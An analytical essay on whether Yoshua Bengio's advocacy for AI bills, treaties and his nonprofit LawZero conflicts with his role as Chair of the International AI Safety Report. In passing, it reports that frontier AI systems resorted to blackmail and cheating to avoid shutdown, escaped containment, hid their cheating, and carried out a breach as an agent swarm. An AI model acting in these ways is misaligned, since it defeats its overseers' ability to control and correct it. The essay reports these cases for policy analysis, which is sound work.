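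There was a strong case for writing the note. Without it, the report would have been out of date on the day it appeared, and the words "including myself" make clear whose judgement it gives. The rules would also have let Bengio change the main text without signing the change, which would have been much worse. His expectation of further progress held up. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes. They also reproduced parts of o3's written reasoning that mentioned the possibility of being in a test. But they warned that pre-release test results, the kind the note had relied on, do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be.

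### The evidence dilemma

The interim report came closest to giving policy advice in its conclusion, where the writers invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that people should guard against serious harm before they are certain of it. They said the principle implied an "urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend resources on understanding and addressing AI risks. In the introduction, however, they had left policymakers to judge "the appropriate level of prudence and caution". A government that rejects the precautionary principle could fairly complain that the writers had made part of that judgement for it.

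In the 2025 edition, Bengio and his writers presented the same problem as an "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take early, on limited evidence, might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". Waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even "make mitigation impossible" if AI abilities advanced suddenly. Their example of how fast a problem can grow was cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. As they describe it, waiting has the worse possible outcome, because a government can repeal an unnecessary rule but can do nothing once mitigation is impossible. A reader who accepted both descriptions would lean towards acting early, as Bengio does.

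The 2026 wording is more balanced. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues wrote that governments acting too early risk "ineffective or even harmful" measures. They now described the risk of waiting as vulnerability to "potentially serious negative impacts", and the summary of the dilemma no longer includes the phrase about impossible mitigation. If the Chair was using the dilemma to argue for regulation, he let that argument weaken while he was publicly supporting particular laws.

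A sceptic could still object that describing evidence as slow to arrive implies that it will arrive, whereas the lack of evidence for some risks may mean that they are small. The writers partly answered this in the 2025 section on loss of control, where they told policymakers to consider both the cost of preparing and the possibility that the risk would never materialise. They also said that early warning systems "may reduce this dilemma". Some of these systems trigger safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Saying that these measures might help is not the same as recommending them, but the writers included them because they had chosen to describe the problem as one of timing.

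### The change to "emerging risks"

The 2026 edition lost more content through its narrower scope than through changes in wording. Bias, the environment, privacy and copyright filled about 29 pages of the 2025 report. None of them has its own section in 2026, and neither does market concentration or the gap between countries in AI research.

Bengio and colleagues said the change would complement the UN's work, and they gave two scientific reasons for it: careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and the evidence dilemma is "most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest". They also appealed to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. The declaration singled out risks at the frontier of AI, including misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks, and mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy as broader concerns. This let them present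 the change as a return to the report's original purpose.

These reasons explain some of the choices better than others. In 2025 the writers listed scams, non-consensual sexual imagery, biased outputs, unreliability and privacy violations as well-established harms. A year later they kept scams, the imagery and unreliability as emerging risks, but dropped bias and privacy. They also kept labour markets, one of the broadest social concerns AI raises, and added a section on human autonomy that covers companion chatbots. Each decision can be defended, for instance because better models make fraud easier, but the word "emerging" isn't enough to explain why some harms were included and others were not.

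The change also reversed some of what the Chair and his critic had asked for in 2024. Bengio had promised more on the environment, and the 2025 report expanded that section from about one page to 11. Seoighe had asked for more on human rights, which the 2026 writers placed among the broader concerns that other assessments consider. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the same edition that for India and the global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that "fair access to compute and data" is also essential. He did not present this as criticism, but the writers had dropped the section on unequal AI research, in which access to computing power was a central topic.

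Loss of control, the risk Bengio fears most, did not take up much of the space freed by the report's narrower scope, which suggests that he did not narrow the report to make room for it. By the page numbers in the tables of contents, the section on loss of control filled about 3 of the 83 pages before the conclusion in 2024, 10 of 214 in 2025 and 8 of 146 in 2026. Its share rose from a little under 4% to a little over 5%, and most of that increase came before the change of scope. The change had a stronger effect on the report's overall impression. Someone who reads only the 2026 edition will learn a great deal about misuse and about systems that evade oversight, but very little about discrimination, which the interim report called a "well-evidenced problem". That picture is closer to Bengio's public warnings than the earlier one was, even if each section is accurate.

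### The disclaimers

The disclaimer in the 2024 and 2025 editions says that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair". In 2026 Bengio and colleagues changed this to "does not necessarily represent". Each edition says the same about the other contributors and the supporting governments. The writers did not explain the added word, which may be only a legal correction.

The change makes the disclaimer more accurate. Bengio had the final say on the text and presumably agreed with most of it, so the flat denial was hard to believe, and in the 2025 edition it appeared a few pages before a first-person note giving his own opinion. But the change also weakens the separation between the report and its Chair. In 2025 a diplomat could cite the disclaimer as proof that the report did not state Bengio's opinions, but a year later could say only that the two might differ. Neither version shows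 where they differ, and Bengio could have helped by listing the findings he would have put more strongly or more cautiously.

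## Support for California's SB 1047 while the first report was being written

In August 2024, Bengio signed a letter and wrote a magazine article urging California's leaders to enact SB 1047. The interim report had come out less than three months earlier, and his team was writing the full one. Scott Wiener, a state senator, had introduced the bill that February to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Bengio's support for the bill allows a more direct check for slant in the full report than his general warnings do, because that report, published in January 2025, discusses most of the duties the bill would have imposed.

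### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and versions of them fine-tuned (trained further on extra data) at a cost of over $10 million. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would qualify.

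The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

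Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. A shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies others had downloaded. The protocol would have had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for ordering a shutdown. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the state's attorney general the full version on request. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test it and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

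The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from January 2026, have an independent firm audit it every year. The bill barred it from punishing employees who warned the state about dangers, and allowed the attorney general to sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. A court could add damages. A developer that had taken reasonable care to prevent a disaster could avoid liability for it.

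The bill also created a nine-member board to approve updates to the definition of a covered model. Its members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, or do anything incompatible with their duties. The report's February 2024 rules set no such conditions for its Chair.

### The sequence of events

| Date | SB 1047 | The report |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces the bill | The UK publishes the rules |
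| May 2024 | The state senate passes the bill | Interim report published and presented at the Seoul summit |
| 7 August | Letter by Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | Work on the full report under way |
| 15 August | Bengio's article in Fortune | |
| 19 and 22 August | Legislators amend the bill | |
| 28 and 29 August | Both houses pass the final text | |
| 29 September | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it | |
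| 5 December | | Writing period ends |
| 29 January 2025 | | Full report published |

TIME noted that Bengio and Hinton had backed the bill before the letter. Bengio's support may have overlapped with the writing of the interim report, so a comparison with the January 2025 text cannot assume that the interim report was written before he backed the bill.

The interim report was the only edition that California's legislators could have read while considering SB 1047. The full report appeared four months after the bill was vetoed, and its writers kept working for nearly ten weeks after the veto. A Chair who wanted to save SB 1047 therefore had little to gain by slanting the full report, although he might have hoped to help a later bill.

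The version that Bengio campaigned for also differed slightly from the one that passed. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a record of the bill's drafts, lists two sets of amendments in the week after his article. In early August, according to TIME, critics objected to a requirement that developers give "reasonable assurances" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text instead required developers to take reasonable care. A California Assembly committee had earlier proposed starting the audits in 2028, but the final text set the start for 2026.

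### What Bengio argued

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". Its four signatories pointed out that developers would not need a licence or permission from an agency, would assess their own risks, and would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe. Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. The signatories replied that if so, companies should have no trouble accepting responsibility for them, and that if the dangers were real, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared. The first half of this reply is weaker than it sounds, because a company can consider a risk imaginary and still object to paying for audits and lawyers.

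They disputed the charge that the bill would drive start-ups out of California, arguing that few start-ups could afford a $100 million model, that large developers had already promised many of the same measures, and that Europe and China regulated AI more strictly. The bill covered anyone doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, was the only one of the four without a role in the report.

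Bengio wrote *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024) in reply to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. He argued that turning companies' voluntary promises into law would stop careless competitors from gaining an advantage. He also rejected the complaint that the bill would hurt open-source AI, citing a freely available model that the developer could no longer withdraw, even though people were using it to generate child sexual abuse images on a massive scale, against its terms of use.

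Bengio praised SB 1047 for relying on developers' "self-assessments of risk", and in the next paragraph wrote that society could not let companies "grade their own homework". These statements are compatible if the law penalizes careless self-assessment and requires audits, but he didn't explain this. He also hoped for "additional key amendments" without specifying them.

Some of the signatories' claims were about evidence, the report's own subject. Describing themselves as "some of the experts who understand these systems most", they were confident that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary. They saw a "real possibility" of catastrophe within years rather than decades. In the January 2025 report, Bengio and his writers recorded that some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others feared society-wide harm within a few years. A scientist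 can report a range of opinion and hold a view at one end of it, so the two positions are consistent.

The two texts differ more on innovation. In August, Bengio and his fellow signatories called the claim that the bill would hamper innovation "false". In January, he and his colleagues on the International AI Safety Report declined to discuss how regulation might affect the speed of AI development.

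### How Bengio was identified

Bengio signed the August letter as a professor at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. The biography below his Fortune article also listed him as scientific director of Mila. TIME called him one of the "godfathers of AI". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener's office described him as one of the two most cited AI researchers ever. The campaign group Center for AI Policy included him among "expert computer scientists" in its statement *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024). None of these descriptions mentioned that he chaired the International AI Safety Report.

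Neither the letter nor the article cited the interim report. In the article, Bengio mentioned the safety promises that companies had made at the Seoul summit, but not that he had delivered a report there. This kept the report's authority out of the campaign, and the letter gave no impression that a panel from thirty countries supported the bill. But legislators also didn't learn from the letter that one of the experts vouching for the evidence was leading an international assessment of it. Bengio could have told them in one sentence that he chaired the report, that it recommended no policies and that he was writing for himself.

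Another letter, the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), urged Newsom to sign the bill. About 80 people signed it, including Bengio, and a footnote said they did so in their personal capacities. The letter listed Bengio's posts at the university and Mila but again left out his chairmanship of the report.

TIME did report that Li's start-up had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was fighting the bill. Journalists routinely look for financial interests of this kind, but they may not have thought of a chairmanship as an interest.

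Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had "facilitated" Bengio's article, which could mean anything from finding an editor to helping with the draft. Either way, Bengio had some help from the bill's author. After the veto, Wiener used the standing of scientists to defend the bill's factual basis, saying that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it and that any suggestion it lacked empirical evidence was "patently absurd". In its statement, his office cited Bengio's article, a survey of AI researchers, and opinion polls, but not the interim report, in which Bengio and his colleagues had reviewed the evidence four months earlier and found much of it contested.

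### The bill's duties in the January 2025 report

The report recommends no policies, but it assesses the methods that a law like SB 1047 depends on. The table compares these assessments with the bill's main provisions.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | January 2025 report | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Computing power is easy to measure but "an unreliable proxy for risk" | Questions |
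| Safety protocol | Developer writes it, follows it and publishes a redacted copy | Some companies have voluntary versions; most risk management efforts are "not yet validated, standardised, or widely used" | Mixed |
| Testing | Before release, with records that allow outsiders to repeat it | Necessary, but existing tests often miss hazards | Mixed |
| Shutdown | Developer can stop training and all copies it controls | Human override can be "essential" where danger is high, but is often impractical | Mixed |
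| Audits | Independent and yearly from 2026 | Companies' own assessments are "insufficient for proper oversight", but outside audits need more expertise and access than auditors have | Mostly favours |
| Liability | Attorney general can sue developers who fail to take reasonable care | Responsibility for harm is hard to establish | Takes no side |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | Protections are "expected to be an important part" of governing advanced AI | Favours |

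The entry on whistleblowers is the most favourable. In August the four professors had "strongly" endorsed this part of the bill. The International AI Safety Report says the protections are expected to be important, without saying who expects this, and cites a single source. The wording comes close to a recommendation, but the entry is one row in a long table of risk management practices.

Critics of SB 1047 could have used more of the report than its supporters could. The bill determined which models it covered partly by computing power. The report called that measure unreliable, though it also noted that computing power is relevant to many kinds of risk and that developers know it long before any harm occurs. The only source cited for the measure's unreliability is marked with an asterisk, which the report uses for work from AI companies.

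The report's findings on testing matter more, because nearly everything in the bill depended on developers being able to tell whether a model could cause critical harm. In their letter, the academics acknowledged that some opponents thought the science needed to develop further before a law required any tests. The report partly supported those opponents. It found no fully validated way to judge how likely or severe the harms from general-purpose AI are, and said that policies relying on such judgements needed a "substantially more mature field of risk assessment". The academics had answered that companies were already testing their models and that the law should not leave this optional. They could also have quoted the report, which warned that companies were releasing models faster than anyone could evaluate them.

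The bill's shutdown requirement is only partly comparable to what the writers discussed, which was a person watching a system and overriding its decisions, as a driver can in a car with an autonomous mode. They warned that this doesn't work when decisions come too fast, as in a chat service with millions of users, and that people tend to trust automated systems too much. A shutdown instead halts all of a developer's copies at once. The writers also noted that nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The bill's exemption for copies outside the developer's control reflects the same problem.

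The report's passage on liability discusses why an injured party may be unable to show who was negligent. Even developers struggle to explain why a model acted as it did, and companies treat their methods as trade secrets. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions back to it. The report describes tools that could help, such as logs and identifiers for an AI system's actions, but does not suggest that a law should require them.

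The report is closest to Bengio's campaign where it explains why companies might neglect safety. The writers argued that AI models are expensive to develop but cost little to run for each extra user, so a company that gets ahead can capture much of the market, which tempts developers to cut corners. A company that adopted strict standards alone might fall behind. They also compared possible harms from AI to pollution, which mostly harms people other than the polluter. Bengio had used the competition argument in Fortune to argue that the law had to bind every company. But the report includes caveats that his article lacks. Its writers acknowledged that there were no direct studies of safety spending in the AI market, and noted that a company that releases a risky model may damage its own reputation.

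These similarities are weaker evidence of influence because the ideas were common. Audits, testing and incident reporting are standard in other dangerous industries, and the report's table lists more than two dozen such practices, so almost any AI safety bill would have matched several of them. The bill and the report also drew on the same promises by AI companies, and Bengio may have backed the bill because of the same research that informed the report.

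The differences are more informative, because a Chair determined to make the evidence favour SB 1047 would probably have removed the remark about computing power and softened the criticism of safety tests. Their presence is good evidence against crude distortion, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias, for example in how much space the report gave to competitive pressure. Researchers could improve on this comparison by asking readers who don't know about the bill how far each relevant passage supports regulation, then doing the same with reviews of the field by scientists who had taken no position on SB 1047.

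### Supporters and possible opponents among the contributors

Hinton and Russell, who signed the August letter, were both Senior Advisers to the January 2025 report. Hinton was new to the role, so Bengio added a fellow campaigner to his advisers around the time of the campaign. Hinton and Russell also signed the academics' letter, as did two members of the writing group, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley.

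Only two of the 32 Senior Advisers and two of the 29 writers were signatories. The academic signatories said they held differing views about the bill and the risks. But the count understates the supporters' influence, because Bengio, who had the final say over the report, also supported the bill.

The two sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor, did not sign the academics' letter, but that does not show what they thought of the bill. They could object to a passage that favoured the bill, though Bengio could overrule them.

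Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts of the January 2025 report, and they had more obvious reasons to resist text that favoured the bill. The Nation (2024) reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed it. Their staff could have challenged a passage that made audits or liability look better than the evidence allowed, but they could also have pressed for text that made these measures look worse than the evidence allowed. The list of reviewers shows only that people with opposing interests saw the text before it was published.

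### Objections in 2024

Kohler and Klaus (2024) observed in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that the bill exposed divisions within the AI community. By supporting it, Bengio had taken a side in a dispute among the scientists whose disagreements he was supposed to describe impartially. His opponents could easily have questioned his impartiality as chair, but the objections that TIME and The Nation reported were all about the bill.

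Andreessen Horowitz set up a website to urge people to write to the legislature against the bill. Li, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also spoke out against it. Industry groups and investors said the bill would stifle innovation, harm open-source developers and let China take the lead. Some critics thought it would require a "kill switch" in open models. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter of national security for the federal government. A Microsoft lobbyist said the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law.

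Bengio answered several of these points. He agreed that federal rules would be better, but wrote that Congress was deadlocked and that states had to act. On open models, he pointed to the bill's exemption for copies that a developer no longer controlled. He did not discuss whether the Chair of a policy-neutral report should campaign, and none of the critics in these accounts had asked him to.

Many of the bill's opponents may not have known that Bengio was the Chair, because people rarely mentioned it. LeCun probably knew, having worked in the same field as Bengio for decades, but he had plenty to say against the bill itself. Opponents also had little to gain from mentioning the chairmanship, because it would have reminded legislators that governments trusted Bengio's judgement.

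The silence is therefore poor evidence that his advocacy did not harm trust in the report. Governments' continued participation is slightly better evidence. The panel still had members from 30 countries in January 2025, though officials in most of them had no particular reason to follow a California bill.

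## Advocacy and new roles in 2025 and 2026

The first full report came out in January 2025, and less than three months later Bengio was backing another bill in California. By October 2026 he had also endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence, asked the UN Security Council for licensing and international agreements, and founded LawZero, a nonprofit to which Canada and Germany have promised up to CAD$300 million. The table lists his main public positions in this period.

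| Date | Occasion | What Bengio supported | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2025 | Letter to California lawmakers | SB 813, which offers AI developers legal protections if they accept outside assessment | Bill |
| June 2025 | Passage of New York's RAISE Act | Compulsory safety plans for the largest developers | Bill (support reported indirectly) |
| 9 July 2025 | Statement for a sponsor of California's SB 53 | Published safety protocols and incident reports | Bill |
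| 22 October 2025 | Open statement | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe | Prohibition |
| 3 February 2026 | Interview about the second full report | An international agreement on AI | Treaty |
| 15 September 2026 | Interview in Montréal | Treaties and institutions to govern AI | Warning and treaty |
| 23 September 2026 | Speech to the UN Security Council | Licences, compulsory insurance and international agreements | Warning, regulation and treaty |
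| October 2026 | Letter from about 400 scientists | An international body to oversee containment and incident reporting | International regulation |

These positions affect his neutrality as Chair in different ways. A warning that AI agents are evading control is a claim about evidence, and anyone can compare it with the report. When Bengio backs a bill, he also judges who should pay to reduce a risk, a judgement the report leaves to governments. A call for a treaty involves the same judgement, but nobody can compare the treaty's duties and penalties with the report's findings until they are drafted. The call may still be more awkward for the report than support for a bill, because the governments that would have to sign a treaty also nominate Bengio's advisers, while California's senators have no part in producing the report.

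### Three state bills

Fathom (2025), an AI policy nonprofit, published the letter for SB 813. Under the version that Bengio and 20 others endorsed, California's attorney general would accredit independent organisations to write safety standards and assess developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part. The scheme was much lighter than SB 1047. Hinton, Russell and Lessig signed again. Bengio listed his affiliations as the Université de Montréal and Mila, and did not mention the report.

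The signatories were confident that independent experts could "devise strong safety standards", and they called the scheme "evidence-based". Bengio's report had expressed less confidence that January, particularly in the expertise of outside auditors. SB 813 might have been a good way to build that expertise, but the letter cited no evidence that it would.

SB 53 was Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047. It required developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report major incidents to the attorney general, and it protected whistleblowers. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, quoted Bengio in its press release. He said that by advancing SB 53, California was "taking a step towards" dealing with severe and possibly irreversible harms. He cited recent evidence that frontier systems "can resort to" blackmail and cheating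 to avoid being shut down. The 2026 report described related behaviour but added that systems did not consistently show the relevant abilities in deployment. Bengio's statement was accurate without this caveat, but a legislator could easily have taken it to describe AI products in ordinary use.

SB 53 became law in September 2025. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act urged their own state to follow (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*), and it did so on 19 December. The evidence that Bengio supported the RAISE Act is weaker than the evidence that he supported the California bills. Zeff (2025) named him and Hinton among "safety advocates" in an account of the bill's passage, *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. That suggests he backed it, but a signature or a quotation would be better evidence.

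### Lawmakers cite the report

During the fight over SB 1047, Bengio and the bill's author had left the report out of their arguments, but lawmakers cited it in 2025. Gounardes (2025) used it to justify the RAISE Act in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. He wrote that the report had warned that "near-future AI systems" might lead to AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks and to society losing control of AI. He left out its finding that some experts thought such risks were decades away. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) repeats the warning and also omits that finding.

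Both New York releases also describe the report as "led by a panel of expert advisors", but Bengio leads it and the panel advises him. A California Assembly committee described this correctly in its analysis of SB 53, which introduced Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI". The analysis also quoted the report's account of the evidence dilemma fairly, including its warnings about both acting too early and waiting.

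A legislator could therefore have encountered Bengio's judgement twice, in his endorsement of a bill and in an international report that described the danger. The two sources are less independent than they look. Gounardes's description of the report hid the connection, and Encode AI identified Bengio by his university, LawZero and the Turing Award, but not as the report's chair. The report is still much more than Bengio's opinion, and he isn't responsible for Gounardes's mistake. But he could have mentioned his chairmanship when he endorsed SB 53, so that legislators could allow for the overlap.

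### A ban, a speech and a letter

Bengio's proposals became more ambitious in the autumn of 2025. On 22 October, a week after his team released the report's first Key Update, he joined former members of Congress, members of the European Parliament and many others in signing a statement on superintelligence (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The term means AI that would outperform people at almost all intellectual tasks. The statement, quoted by CyberScoop, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in".

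If governments adopted such a ban, they would need somebody to tell them whether scientists had reached the required consensus. The International AI Safety Report exists partly to describe where experts agree, so Bengio or a successor might have to judge whether the evidence justified lifting the ban. A Chair who had publicly asked for the ban would struggle to convince its opponents that this judgment was fair, even if it was.

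Bengio made his most detailed proposals in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He wanted countries to agree that nobody should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was "safe to train and safe to deploy", report all security incidents, obtain licences and carry liability insurance. He compared these requirements with the regulation of medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

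If risk assessment is still as immature as the January 2025 report found, a requirement to prove safety before training could amount to a ban on the most powerful systems until the tests improve. Some people would welcome a ban, but the requirement would go much further than SB 53, and Bengio did not say in the speech what proof would be enough.

He also described the dangers in stronger terms than the report had. He told the Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating. He called the dangers "real and imminent", although he acknowledged that the future was "uncertain and debated". The 2026 report had come out five months before the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had since disclosed that a swarm of AI agents carried out the breach. Bengio's stronger language may reflect this newer evidence,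 so it doesn't necessarily contradict the report.

The scientists' letter of October 2026 was narrower than the speech. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026), signatories from 34 countries wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents. The register would eventually become public. The signatories considered companies' voluntary commitments inadequate and urged organisations testing such systems to adopt containment standards at once, without waiting for governments.

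### LawZero and its funding

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to explain data and make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero hopes to use it to monitor AI agents, block dangerous actions, and help scientists with research.

Donors paid for LawZero's early work. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025, and The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reported that this brought the total raised to more than US$35 million, up from US$30 million at the launch. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a computing centre in Canada. AFP's *'We're losing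 control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) converts this to about US$216 million, roughly six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025. The sum is a maximum, although AFP and BetaKit both reported it as if LawZero already had all of it.

This funding raises a question of conflicting interests that Bengio's opinions alone do not. A scientist who changes his mind about AI risk may hurt his pride, but LawZero needs money for staff and computers. Its case for public funding depends on current AI agents being dangerous and a different design being safer, and the report has to assess the evidence on both points. If new research suggested that ordinary safeguards worked well, Bengio would have to report this as Chair, even though it would weaken the case for funding the organisation he founded.

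LawZero's funding can't explain why Bengio came to fear advanced AI, because he signed the call for a pause in March 2023, more than two years before LawZero existed. LawZero is also a nonprofit with no shareholders, so he doesn't stand to profit as the founder of a successful company would. But a professional interest can affect someone's judgement without making them rich, and his interest in LawZero gives him a reason to hold on to views that he formed honestly.

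The second full report came out on 3 February 2026. Eleven days later, ministers Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger signed an agreement to cooperate on AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Later that month, at a side event to the summit in India that the report was supposed to inform, Solomon said Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

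This doesn't show that the report won LawZero its funding. When the two ministers and a Canadian colleague explained the decision in September, they talked about technological sovereignty, jobs and safety but didn't mention the report. However, LawZero was probably discussing money with Canadian officials while Bengio was finishing an assessment for governments including Canada's. Both funders can also nominate advisers to the report, and Bengio now has more reason to please them.

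### Disclosure and safeguards

Bengio's role at LawZero is public. In its February announcement, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) introduced him as LawZero's scientific director. LawZero also names its main donors, including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Anthony Aguirre of the institute signed the SB 813 letter with Bengio. In its September announcement, LawZero doesn't say how much each donor gave or mention that Bengio, its founder, chairs an assessment of the field it works in.

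Disclosure lets readers look for bias, but someone still has to manage the conflict of interest. Bengio could leave decisions about passages on systems like Scientist AI to another scientist. Neither the report's February release nor LawZero's September release describes such an arrangement. LawZero has an advisory council and an independent board chaired by Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation. They can question how LawZero spends its money, but they have no obvious authority over the report.

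According to BetaKit, LawZero has said it chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Nonprofit status keeps investors from demanding a return, but it offers much less protection from government pressure, particularly now that two governments may supply most of the budget. This doesn't mean that either government has tried to influence LawZero, let alone the report.

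Bengio's other positions make independent supervision harder, because the people best placed to notice a conflict in his work on the report belong to institutions that also work with him elsewhere. Mila first housed LawZero and hosts part of the report's secretariat, and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, helps govern or advise LawZero. The rest of the secretariat works at the UK AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) named Bengio as a member of the project's advisory board. Senior scientists routinely accept such posts, and this one is unremarkable by itself.

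The conflict was clearest at the Security Council. A week after LawZero announced its funding, Bengio told governments that they must work together on technical solutions "that make AI safe by design", a phrase LawZero also uses for its own technology. He said he was working towards AI that would remain under human control, but he didn't name LawZero or mention its funding. He may well be right that governments should pay for this research, and other groups besides LawZero would benefit. But he led an organisation in the field he was recommending, and he should have told the Council so.

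### Speaking as a researcher

Bengio sometimes separates his own opinions from his work as Chair. In the February 2026 interview with Transformer, the journalist marked two of his statements as a researcher's opinion. The first was his call for an international agreement. The second was his answer on whether anyone would solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) before AI transforms society. Bengio said he didn't know, and that he was not confident enough to "retire and let others do it".

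The journalist didn't label Bengio's best-known line from the interview, in which he said that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Transformer used a version of that remark as its headline and identified him as Chair directly below. In the report's press release the same day, he had called the same gap "a critical challenge" without saying who should close it. The interview remark is too vague to support any particular law, so it did little harm. But it shows that labelling two answers can't protect the report when the headline comes from an unlabelled one.

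It is also hard to tell where a label stops applying. After the remark on international agreements, Bengio complained that people pay too little attention to how companies could use AI to preserve monopolies and how politicians could use it to keep power. He later told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three global threats from AI. Yet the 2026 report has no separate section on market concentration, the closest topic the previous edition covered. If Bengio had been using the report to promote his own concerns, he would probably have kept that section.

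Other journalists rarely confused Bengio's opinions with the report's findings, mainly because they didn't mention the report. AFP described him as a professor, a Turing Award winner and LawZero's founder when it quoted his call for "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". The News International called him an AI pioneer. BetaKit's only reference to the report was a link to an earlier story about it. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, published in November 2026, opens by calling him the most cited living scientist and one of the "godfathers" of AI.

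Readers of these articles were unlikely to mistake his proposals for the report's recommendations. But many couldn't have known that Bengio, who was asking for treaties, also led an assessment meant to be neutral on policy. AFP did report LawZero's government funding alongside his views, which was probably the more useful disclosure. Bengio could also mention both roles, at least in his own speeches and letters, where journalists can't cut the explanation.

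### What his opponents objected to

Transformer, AFP, BetaKit and The News International quoted nobody who objected to Bengio holding these roles at the same time. His opponents disagreed with him about AI without arguing that he had a conflict of interest. LeCun did not sign the October 2026 letter, and attributed the recent security incidents to engineering failures, not existential risks. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, thought the EU's AI Act already dealt adequately with rogue AI systems. Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes" the day before Bengio spoke to AFP.

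A critic could still object that Bengio helps to define the problem as Chair, campaigns for governments to act on it, and leads an organisation that governments pay to develop a solution. Success in any of these roles makes the others more influential. His defenders could reply that governments asked him to lead the report because of his expertise, and that the same expertise makes him well suited to look for a solution. They could add that the report repeatedly includes findings inconvenient for him, such as its criticism of AI safety tests.

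That reply is a good reason to involve Bengio in all of this work, but it doesn't explain why he also needs the final say over the report. He could advise on the sections about loss of control and AI safeguards while a scientist with no stake in LawZero decided their wording. He could then campaign and raise money without also deciding how the report describes the evidence for his own approach.

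## How IPCC rules handle bias, interests and wording

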